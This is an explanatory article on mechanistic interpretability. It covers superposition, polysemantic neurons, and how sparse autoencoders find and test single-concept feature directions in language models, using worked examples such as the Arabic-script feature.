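# Finding and Labelling Single-Concept Directions in Language Models

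## Why single neurons are hard to read, and what a direction is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. For each piece of text it takes in, its internal state is a long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what such networks compute, need to know what those numbers stand for. Giving each number its own meaning mostly fails for language models, so much of the work since 2023 involves finding directions in the space of all such lists, where each direction stands for one concept. Each direction then gets a label, which is a short written description of the concept. Software does most of the finding and labelling, and people check samples.

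### From text to a prediction

Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, or sometimes single bytes of a character. The model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and it passes the lists for the tokens in the text through layers that revise them. A list of n numbers gives the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, so mathematicians call it a vector. The list for one token at one layer is an activation vector.

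In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" three words earlier. The MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) then processes each token separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, a running total called the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector after any layer as the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added up to that point, leaving aside some rescaling.

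Each neuron in an MLP layer has a fixed vector of weights. The layer takes the dot product of the incoming vector and these weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function to get the neuron's activation. The simplest version of this function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds a second fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. An MLP layer with 512 neurons has an activation vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron.

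After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it was 0.5.

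### The neuron with four topics

To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can run a lot of text through the model, collect the tokens that activate the neuron, and look for something they share. A similar approach sometimes works very well with image models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) points to neurons that detect curves in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. But InceptionV1 also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and Elhage and colleagues think neurons that respond to a single concept are rare in large language models.

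The best-known example of a hard-to-read neuron in a language model comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), one of the founding studies of the methods described here. The study used a small transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. One of those neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, and no ordinary concept covers all four. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one concept monosemantic.

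When a polysemantic neuron is active, an observer cannot tell which of its topics is present, and switching it off to remove Korean may well disturb citations too. A concept may also have no neuron to itself. Bricken and colleagues looked for neurons whose top twenty examples included Arabic script. They found one, and only one of its twenty examples was in Arabic script. Yet the model does predict Arabic text, so the information must be somewhere in the model.

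### Directions

A direction is a unit vector in activation space. It is a list of numbers, one per coordinate, whose squares sum to one and which set the relative weight of each coordinate. A single neuron is the direction with a one in that neuron's place and zeros everywhere else.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions, and that the strength of a concept on a given token is a length along its direction. If several concepts are present, their contributions add up. Bricken and colleagues write the activation vector x as

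x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant offset, each d is a direction, and each f is a single number for how strongly that direction is present.

Suppose a model has two neurons, and one concept has the direction (0.71, 0.71) while another has the direction (0.71, −0.71). If only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is (1.41, 1.41). If only the second is present at that strength, the vector is (1.41, −1.41). Each neuron changes with both concepts, so each looks polysemantic. We can recover a concept's strength by multiplying the vector by the concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. For (1.41, 1.41), this gives 2 for the first concept and 0 for the second, which are the correct strengths. The concepts do not interfere with each other, and the neurons look mixed only because their axes don't line up with the concepts'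 directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this 45-degree rotation to illustrate that mixed neurons can be a property of the coordinate system alone.

There is little reason to expect the axes of the residual stream to line up with concepts. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for word vectors. If you apply an invertible transformation to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, but every coordinate means something different. In an MLP layer, ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status and makes it possible, though not necessary, for concepts to line up with neurons.

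Some of the evidence for the hypothesis predates transformers. In word vectors from the early 2010s, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", which suggests that gender is a direction, though researchers have disputed how much this example proves. The way neurons compute gives another reason to expect directions. A neuron compares its input with a template, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a concept stored as a direction in one step, whereas a concept stored in a more complex format would take several layers to decode.

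Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts are directions, from a strong one, in which all of them are. Simple linear classifiers succeed on activation vectors, and adding a direction to the vector shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. Both results support the weak version. Several published counterexamples, including concepts that need more than one dimension, count against the strong version. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation, which seems about right.

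### More concepts than dimensions

If concepts only sat at an angle to the neurons, a rotation would line each concept up with its own neuron. This can't work if there are more concepts than neurons, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the pigeonhole argument for why. A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, and a model of text could use far more concepts than that, including every programming language, well-known person and turn of legal phrasing.

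The superposition hypothesis, as Elhage and colleagues state it, is that models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of directions that can be nearly, rather than exactly, perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so when one concept is present, a reading along any direction that overlaps with its own shows a faint false signal.

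Interference between overlapping concepts is tolerable because most concepts are absent from most tokens. If two overlapping concepts each occur on one token in a thousand, and do so independently, they occur together on only one token in a million, so serious interference is very rare. When only one of them is active, it produces a faint false signal for the other, which a threshold such as ReLU can remove.

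Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case. Two concepts are each present with probability p, independently, and the model has one number in which to store both. It stores +1 if only the first concept is present, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if neither is. One ReLU reads the positive part and another reads the negative part. The scheme fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel to 0 and both are read as absent. Its expected squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one concept perfectly and always treating the other as absent. At p = 1/100, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing the number reduces the error fiftyfold, and sharing stays better for any p below one half. The ReLU is essential because a purely linear reading never recovers more than half of the variance of either concept, however rare they are.

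Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces such arrangements by itself. They trained a small network to represent five artificial concepts of unequal importance in two dimensions, with a ReLU at the output. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

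This proves that superposition can happen in small networks with synthetic data, but the paper says it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Four years later, Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Methods that assume superposition have extracted millions of directions from these models, many of them much cleaner than neurons, but those methods can return readable directions even when there is no superposition.

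### Why training can prefer a muddled neuron

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. A rotation produces them, as described above. Random starting weights can also put several concepts on one neuron, even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Bricken and colleagues describe another cause, the loss itself, using an example small enough to check by hand.

Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off. The text contains four concepts, A, B, C and D, which are equally common and never appear together, and a different token follows each one. The model can make one prediction when the neuron is on and another when it is off.

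If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty a quarter of the time, and its loss is zero. The rest of the time it has to spread its probability evenly over three tokens, and its loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron instead fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss because an on/off signal carries the most information when on and off are equally likely, and a neuron reserved for one concept in four is on only a quarter of the time.

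A and B produce exactly the same activation in this example, so nothing later in the network can separate them, and no choice of directions can recover the difference. This is not superposition, and it is worse than overlap or rotation, where a better choice of directions can separate the concepts.

The example comes from a failed attempt by Bricken and colleagues to train language models whose neurons each represented one concept. They forced activations to be sparse during training, at the extreme letting only one neuron be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still not readable, for the reason shown by the arithmetic above. The team concluded that changing the architecture would not produce fully monosemantic language models, and turned to taking ordinary trained models apart instead. Other groups have since returned to designing models to be readable, and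 Barez and colleagues describe recent attempts that force most weights or activations to zero during training. Those attempts must do more than remove superposition to get one concept per neuron.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the difficulty in reading a real model's neurons comes from superposition, how much from rotation, and how much from the loss or the starting weights.

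### Finding first, naming second

Reading a model by its directions involves two jobs, and the first is to find the directions. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can do this fairly easily by collecting texts with and without it and training a classifier, or probe, to tell their activation vectors apart. But a probe can only find a concept that someone thought to look for. One direction that Bricken and colleagues found responds specifically to base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) that decodes to ordinary text. A researcher would be unlikely to collect examples of that in advance. Finding such directions therefore requires a method that starts from activation vectors alone, without a list of concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them.

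Inspecting the neurons by hand would have missed most of these directions. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. In a comment published with the study, he reported that a single neuron accounts well for only 4% of the directions he found. Another 4% need two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% need more than ten.

The search returns features. A feature is a direction together with a rule for calculating how active it is on a given token, and the full set that one autoencoder learns is its dictionary. Each feature has a number, such as 2,357, and a list of coefficients, but no name. The second job is to work out what the feature stands for from the tokens on which it is active and the tokens it makes more likely, and to write that down as a label. The two jobs can go wrong independently. A feature may respond to exactly one concept and have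 the wrong label, or a label may fit a feature's strongest examples but miss that the weaker ones are about something else.

People can do the second job well, but too slowly to cover every feature. Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from a single layer of 512 neurons. One author rated 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which were which. At five minutes per feature, the largest dictionary would take about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, for one layer of a model that can barely write a sentence. Dictionaries for larger models contain millions of features. OpenAI researchers had already shown in 2023 that one language model could do this kind of work on another by having GPT-4 label GPT-2's neurons. Bricken and colleagues then had Anthropic's Claude label features in the same way.

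## Finding directions with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has to solve a problem that mathematicians call sparse dictionary learning. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field solved a version of it for photographs, under the name sparse coding. They searched for small patterns that could be added together, a few at a time, to produce any patch of a natural image. Most of the patterns they found were short edges at particular positions and angles, similar to what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

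Other researchers applied such methods to word vectors in the 2010s, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied one to a transformer's residual stream in 2021. In 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported training a sparse autoencoder, a simpler and faster relative of these methods, on a one-layer transformer. Two founding studies of 2023 build on that report, one by Bricken and colleagues and the other, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues.

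### Why activity has to be sparse

Suppose a dictionary consists of three unit directions in a plane, d₁, d₂ and d₃, each 120 degrees from the other two. This dictionary is overcomplete, meaning that it has more directions than the space has dimensions. Because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, adding the same amount to the strengths of all three directions doesn't change the resulting vector. The strengths (2, 0, 0), (3, 1, 1), (2.5, 0.5, 0.5) and infinitely many others all produce 2d₁, so we can't tell from the vector alone which strengths produced it. If we also know that as few directions as possible are active, the answer must be (2, 0, 0).

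*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition for each vector to have exactly one sparse explanation. If at most k features are active on any token, two different lists of feature strengths differ in at most 2k places. The two lists can therefore never produce the same vector if no set of 2k or fewer directions in the dictionary can cancel to zero. Of the three directions in the plane, no two can cancel, but all three can together, so the guarantee holds for one active feature and fails for two. For example, the strengths (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same vector. Sparse autoencoders avoid this particular case because they don't allow negative strengths.

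Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that with a million concepts, 100 of them active at once, a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts' strengths. A purely linear method, such as a linear probe, needs about 20,000. A typical transformer's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one. The two estimates are order-of-magnitude figures because their formulas leave out constant factors.

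So far we have assumed that we know the directions, but a sparse autoencoder also has to find them. Sparsity helps with this too. If only one of the three directions is active at a time, the activation vectors in the plane lie on three rays from the origin, and the directions are visible in a plot. If all three are usually active at varying strengths, the vectors form a cloud with no visible rays.

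Mathematicians have proved that a dictionary can be recovered if the data are sparse and varied enough. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives such a proof for one modified way of training a sparse autoencoder, assuming that activation vectors follow a particular statistical model. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses guarantees of this kind to explain why sparse autoencoders work. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it requires the dictionary to have certain properties, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that it is poorly understood whether learned dictionaries have them.

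### Training, step by step

The first step is to collect activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues ran their transformer over 40 million passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and sampled the MLP activation vectors of 250 tokens in each passage, for a total of 10 billion vectors. They shuffled them so that each training batch of 8,192 vectors came from many passages. They then trained the autoencoder for a million steps on about 8 billion of the vectors, using each only once. More data made the features look sharper and easier to interpret.

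The encoder then turns each activation vector x into a list of feature activities f:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

W_e is a matrix with one row per feature. The encoder subtracts a constant vector b_d from x, takes the dot product of the result with each row, adds that feature's constant from b_e, and applies ReLU. A negative constant in b_e acts as a threshold, so weak interference from overlapping directions does not activate the feature. For a dictionary of 4,096 features on a layer of 512 neurons, the encoder takes in 512 numbers and outputs 4,096, most of which should be zero.

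The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from these activities:

x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The encoder subtracted the same constant b_d, so the features only have to represent how a vector differs from a fixed typical one. Bricken and colleagues found that the autoencoder failed on toy problems without b_d.

Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants by gradient descent, to make the following loss as small as possible:

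‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the activities multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The researcher wants to keep the number of active features, known as L0, low. But L0 changes only in whole-number jumps, which give gradient descent no slope to follow, so the loss penalizes the sum of activities instead. This penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate the strength of every active feature. Suppose a single feature is present at strength 2 and nothing else is active. The loss as a function of its activity f is (2 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 2 − λ/2 rather than at f = 2.

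The penalty can also be lowered without making the activities sparser. If the decoder doubled the length of a direction and the encoder halved the matching activity, the reconstruction would stay the same and the penalty on that activity would fall by half. Repeating this would push the penalty toward zero. Both studies prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

Some features stop firing during training. A feature that is silent on all the data is dead: it contributes nothing to the reconstruction and its gradient is zero, so it can't recover by itself. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, Bricken and colleagues restarted every feature that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They computed the loss on 819,200 activation vectors and picked one vector for each dead feature, with probability proportional to the square of the vector's loss, which favored the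 vectors that the dictionary reconstructed worst. They rescaled the chosen vector to length one and used it as the feature's new direction. They gave the feature's encoder row the same direction, but a fifth of the average length among living features, so that the restarted feature would fire weakly at first and not disturb the rest. The procedure caused sudden jumps in the loss, and restarting features too often made training break down.

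The encoder row that detects a feature can differ from the direction that rebuilds it. Cunningham and colleagues made them the same for the residual stream, which halves the memory and leaves a single direction for each feature. Bricken and colleagues let them differ, and found that features with similar directions, such as three that respond to kinds of base64 text, had encoder rows that were further apart than their directions, which helps to distinguish the features. In Neel Nanda's replication, the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder row and its direction was only 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees.

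### Three directions and one encoder

The three directions in the plane show what such an encoder can and can't do. Suppose each row of the encoder equals the corresponding direction and all constants are zero. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two.

For the input 2d₁, the three dot products are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1s are interference, and because they are negative, ReLU sets them to zero. The activities are then (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁ exactly.

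For the input d₁ + d₂, the dot products with d₁ and d₂ are both 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the dot product with d₃ is −1. The activities are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder returns only half of the input. The encoder activates the right two features, but each lowers the other's activity by 0.5, and ReLU doesn't correct this because it leaves positive values unchanged. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and every activity is zero.

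So the encoder is exact when one feature is active and wrong when two are, and how much this matters depends on how often two are active together. If each of the three features is independently active on 1% of tokens, then about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of all tokens, that share rises to 57%.

A different encoder would not solve the problem. Doubling every row would fix the reading for d₁ + d₂ but turn the correct (2, 0, 0) into (4, 0, 0). For feature 1 to read correctly at every strength, alone or alongside either of the others, its row would need a dot product of 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. The three directions add up to zero, so their dot products with any row must also add up to zero, but these would add up to 1. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt,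 2024) proves a general version of this. If two or more features can be active at once and there are more features than dimensions, no encoder with one linear step and one simple nonlinearity can recover every sparse list of activities, even when the vectors contain enough information to do so.

In the example too, the input contains enough information to recover the correct activities. The only way to write d₁ + d₂ with at most two active features and no negative strengths is (1, 1, 0), and a method that works in several rounds can find it. The method starts from zero activities. In each round, it subtracts the current reconstruction from the input, feeds the remainder through the encoder, adds the result to the activities and sets any negative values to zero. The first round gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), as above. The remainder is half the input, so the second round gives (0.75, 0.75, 0), the third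 gives (0.875, 0.875, 0), and after ten rounds the error is below a thousandth. Sparse coding algorithms work roughly like this, with the sparsity penalty added, and solve each activation vector from scratch. A sparse autoencoder uses only one round and is trained to make that round as good as possible.

### A deliberately weak method

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classical methods before they settled on the sparse autoencoder, a weaker method. They chose it partly because solving a separate problem for each of 8 billion vectors takes a lot of compute, while the autoencoder needs only one pass per vector.

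Their other reason was a worry that iterative methods might be "too strong", meaning that they could recover features the model itself cannot extract from its own activation vectors. Finding the sparsest exact solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time for every large case, and a language model does not solve it between one layer and the next. A neuron in an MLP layer computes one dot product and one ReLU, as a feature in the encoder does. If no encoder of this kind can detect a concept, a neuron can't detect it in one step either. A direction for that concept might describe the activation vectors accurately even if the model doesn't use it.

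The argument is strongest for the one-layer model they studied, because nothing after its MLP could do the extra rounds of computation. In a deep model, dozens of later layers process the same residual stream and could in principle separate concepts that one step can't. O'Neill and colleagues also found that encoders with an extra hidden layer can produce more interpretable features than a standard sparse autoencoder when trained on GPT-2's activation vectors. This is evidence against the idea that stronger encoders mostly find meaningless features, though the model may not use the interpretable features they find.

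Later experiments suggest that the directions a sparse autoencoder learns are a bigger problem than its one-step encoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made synthetic activation vectors from a known dictionary of concept directions, and held back certain combinations of concepts during training for testing. Sparse autoencoders did poorly on the new combinations. The researchers then kept each autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an iterative solver, which did not solve the problem. When they gave the same solver the true dictionary, it recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size they tried. The learned directions were therefore substantially wrong, and a better encoder can't make up for that. Classical dictionary learning found better directions on small problems but also failed when the number of concepts became large.

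This check was possible only because the data were synthetic, so the true directions were known. On real activation vectors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead compared methods by how well a classifier could use their features. An iterative solver with a learned dictionary beat a later type of sparse autoencoder on all eight datasets they tested with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The iterative approach can therefore help with real data too, but it would first have to use much less compute. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) leaves open which sparse coding algorithms could handle the tens of millions of features in the largest dictionaries.

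### The two founding set-ups

The 2023 studies applied the same basic method to different parts of different models. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models for research. The numbers in the models' names are their parameter counts in millions.

| | Bricken and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer, trained for the study | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M |
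| Source of the activation vectors | MLP layer, after the ReLU | Mainly the residual stream, also MLP layers |
| Length of each vector | 512 | 512 and 1,024 in the residual stream |
| Vectors used in training | About 8 billion | 5 to 50 million |
| Features in the dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | Half to eight times the vector's length |
| L1 penalty | 0.004 for the largest dictionary | 0.00086 for the residual stream, 0.00032 for MLP layers |

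The penalties in the two studies are not comparable, because Bricken and colleagues average the squared error over the vector's coordinates while Cunningham and colleagues' formula sums it, and because the activation vectors differ in scale.

Bricken and colleagues chose a one-layer model partly because a feature's effect on the output is easy to calculate there. With no later layers, each feature raises or lowers the logits almost in proportion to its activity. They also expected a small model to have fewer concepts to find, and its size let them train it on 100 billion tokens, far more than it needed, which they hoped would give cleaner directions. The dictionaries are much larger than the layer. The autoencoder with 4,096 features has about 4.2 million weights, 32 times the roughly 131,000 in the MLP layer's two matrices.

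Bricken and colleagues studied this dictionary of 4,096 features more closely than their others. Of these features, 168 did not fire on any of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. They excluded both groups, 11% of the dictionary, from further analysis. They could interpret almost none of the very rare features in their dictionaries, and think these are a by-product of training the autoencoder rather than something in the transformer.

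Nanda's replication had a more severe version of the same problem. He found no dead features, but more than half of the features in his dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired. The same direction appeared when he trained with other random seeds, so it may be a real property of the model, but he could not work out what it meant.

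Cunningham and colleagues showed that the method also works on models with several layers. One training run took less than an hour on a single GPU. The method clearly succeeded on the residual stream but had mixed success on MLP layers, where many features became inactive. In a dictionary with twice as many features as the layer has neurons, fewer than half might stay active enough to study. That left fewer usable features than neurons, so the dictionary was not overcomplete in practice. Letting the encoder and decoder differ kept more features active. The peer-reviewed version, from 2024, lists its authors in a different order, so later work often cites the study as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

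Neither team had a reliable metric for the quality of a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues tried measuring the total information needed to describe the activation vectors with a given dictionary, hoping that the best dictionary would need the least. But this measure did not track how interpretable the features looked, and some autoencoders with hundreds of active features per token scored better than sparser ones. The team instead read features by hand, checked how many were alive and how often they fired, monitored the reconstruction error, and tested on toy problems with known answers.

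Choosing λ is also a matter of judgement. When Cunningham and colleagues varied this penalty, sparsity and accuracy traded off smoothly, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural setting. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activation vectors into sparse features, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments.

### Loss recovered

Squared error is hard to interpret, because a small error that removes information the model uses might matter more than a large one that removes only noise. A more informative test puts the rebuilt vectors back into the model and measures how much worse it gets at predicting text.

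This takes three measurements on the same text. The first is the model's ordinary loss. For the second, the researcher replaces every activation vector in the layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction. For the third, the researcher replaces every activation vector with zeros, which removes the layer's contribution entirely. Loss recovered is the share of the damage from zeroing that the reconstruction avoids:

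loss recovered = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − ordinary loss)

If the ordinary loss were 3.00, the loss with zeros 4.00 and the loss with the reconstruction 3.21, loss recovered would be 79%. Bricken and colleagues report that percentage for their dictionary of 4,096 features and 94.5% for their dictionary of 131,072.

They advise taking both figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expect a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last, and 79% of the loss may correspond to a much smaller share of the features. They also don't think all their features are fully monosemantic or interpretable, so the percentages overstate how well the layer is understood. Finally, a model with a zeroed layer may be an unfairly bad baseline, which would make any reconstruction look good. In informal experiments,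 they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer.

More fundamentally, the percentage of loss recovered does not measure understanding. The activation vectors in this study come after the ReLU, so they have no negative coordinates, and a dictionary of the 512 original neurons would rebuild every vector perfectly. This dictionary would recover 100% of the loss but leave every neuron as polysemantic as before. Loss recovered is only informative alongside a measure of sparsity, such as L0, and a separate check on what the features respond to.

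Cunningham and colleagues report the damage directly as a change in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity on the Pile from 25 to 40, an increase in loss of about 0.47. A percentage measured against zeroing the residual stream would probably have sounded better. Zeroing wipes out everything the model has computed up to that layer, including the identity of the current token, so almost any reconstruction improves on it.

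## Testing whether a direction has one meaning

To find out whether a feature stands for one concept, researchers have to check when that feature fires, when it stays silent, and how it changes the model's output. Bricken and colleagues set out to establish five claims for each feature they examined closely:

1. When the feature fires, the context it supposedly stands for is usually present (specificity).
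2. When the context is present, the feature usually fires (sensitivity).
3. The feature affects the model's output in ways that fit the context.
4. The feature is not simply one of the model's neurons.
5. A similar feature turns up in a second model, which began training from different random weights.

Specificity here means the share of a feature's firings that are correct, which statisticians usually call precision. It matters most for ruling out polysemanticity, because a feature that misses half of all Arabic text can still have a single meaning.

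### A detector for each context

Testing the first two claims requires knowing which of millions of tokens belong to the context. Bricken and colleagues wrote a small program, a detector, for each context. It scores a string s by

log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

which is high if the string is much more probable in that context than in the training text as a whole. They estimated P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the string's tokens. For base64, they treated each character as a random draw from the 64 that the encoding uses, so each one contributes a factor of 1/64, and any other character contributes 10⁻¹⁰. Earlier text can affect a feature's activity, so the detector takes the highest score among the strings that end at a given token.

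Arabic script is easier to detect because Unicode, the standard that numbers every character, keeps scripts in separate blocks. By Bayes' rule, the ratio above equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). The detector sets the numerator to 1 if every character in the string is Arabic and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. If 0.13% of text is in Arabic script, a purely Arabic string scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6, while a string with one Latin letter scores about −16.

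The team picked features for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 partly because these contexts are easy to define, and they call the selection cherry-picked. Few concepts have such simple rules. A detector for text about fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to write. The four cases can therefore show that very clean features exist, but not that they are typical.

### The Arabic-script feature

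Arabic script makes up 0.13% of training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, which is more than 600 times as large a share. The second share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activity is above 5.

The weak activations are hard to interpret. The learned direction may lie at a slight angle to the one the model uses, and so pick up a little of some neighbouring concepts. Weak activations matter less in a one-layer model because they barely change the logits, and most of this feature's total activity occurs on Arabic text. This argument is weaker for deeper models, where later layers could amplify a small difference.

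The feature does not fire on all Arabic script. In a random sample of text, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A companion feature that is also specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while another companion fires on the first. Because several features represent Arabic script, switching off only the main one would leave part of the concept in place.

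Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activity has a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's output. Correlation combines specificity and sensitivity in one number. For two rare yes/no signals, it is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a feature that was right 81% of the times it fired and never missed an Arabic token would score about 0.9. We can't calculate an exact sensitivity from 0.74 because the feature's activity varies in strength, but 0.74 is what we would expect from a fairly specific feature that misses some Arabic tokens.

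To test the feature's effects, Bricken and colleagues started with its logit weights, which measure how much it directly raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. They calculated these by multiplying the feature's direction by the MLP layer's output weights, then by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, with an approximation for the rescaling in between. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so they shifted the weights to have a median of zero. Most of the Arabic feature's weights are close to zero. A small, separate group far above the rest belongs to Arabic characters and the byte fragments that encode them.

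Logit weights can overstate what a feature does. The weights might be too small to matter, other features might always make the same tokens very unlikely, or the weights might poorly approximate the feature's effect. The team therefore ran the model up to its MLP layer, subtracted the feature's contribution from the activation vector at every token, and ran the rest of the model. In a short Arabic passage, this ablation worsened the prediction of every token in Arabic script and improved the prediction of a full stop. In the examples they show, the only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that Arabic shares with other scripts.

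They also held the feature at the highest value they had observed while the model generated text from the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10", which has an obvious continuation. The generated text matched their interpretation of the feature.

These effects are important evidence because the autoencoder learns only from activation vectors, not from the model's output. Specific firing alone is much weaker evidence. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the transformer and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model, many of the features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file". Such a feature can pass tests of specificity and sensitivity perfectly even though the scrambled model has learned nothing, because the pattern comes from the text.

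The Arabic feature is also not a single neuron. Of its 512 coefficients, 27 are at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest by that measure are all negative. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. This mixture fits the superposition hypothesis, since languages rarely occur together.

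For the fifth claim, the team trained a second transformer with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and learned a dictionary from it. The best match for the Arabic feature has an activity correlation of 0.91 with the original. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match is 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched with neurons. Part of that gap may exist because the search had about eight times as many features as neurons to choose from.

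The logit weights of the two Arabic features correlate at only 0.23, although both features strongly raise Arabic tokens. Most tokens have small weights that look like noise, and these dominate the correlation. In a more extreme case, two features fire on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE in citations. Their activities correlate at 0.98, but their logit weights correlate negatively, because the full stop that follows "pone" is the only token with a high weight in both. The team instead multiplied each feature's activity by its logit weight for the token that came next, and found that features that fired together generally helped predict the same tokens.

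Finding a feature in both models suggests that it is not an accident of one training run. But the two models shared a design and a training set, so patterns in the text could also produce matching features. Dictionaries can also differ between runs, even on the same model.

### When the detector is at fault

| Context | Correlation with the detector | Correlation with the best match in the second model | What the detector or the feature misses |
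|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | The detector rejects spaces and punctuation inside a sequence |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | The feature misses "al-" and the first part of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | The feature may miss the first part of split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The detector accepts hexadecimal strings; the feature misses single digits |

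The base64 feature has by far the lowest correlation with its detector, although the strings on which it fires do look like base64. Bricken and colleagues attribute the low correlation mostly to the detector, which also gives high scores to hexadecimal strings. Programmers use hexadecimal to write numbers in base 16, with only the digits and the letters A to F. The detector scores these strings highly because all of their characters also occur in base64 and the strings are very unlike ordinary text. The dictionary has a separate feature for hexadecimal. The base64 feature correctly doesn't fire on hexadecimal strings, but this lowers its correlation with the detector.

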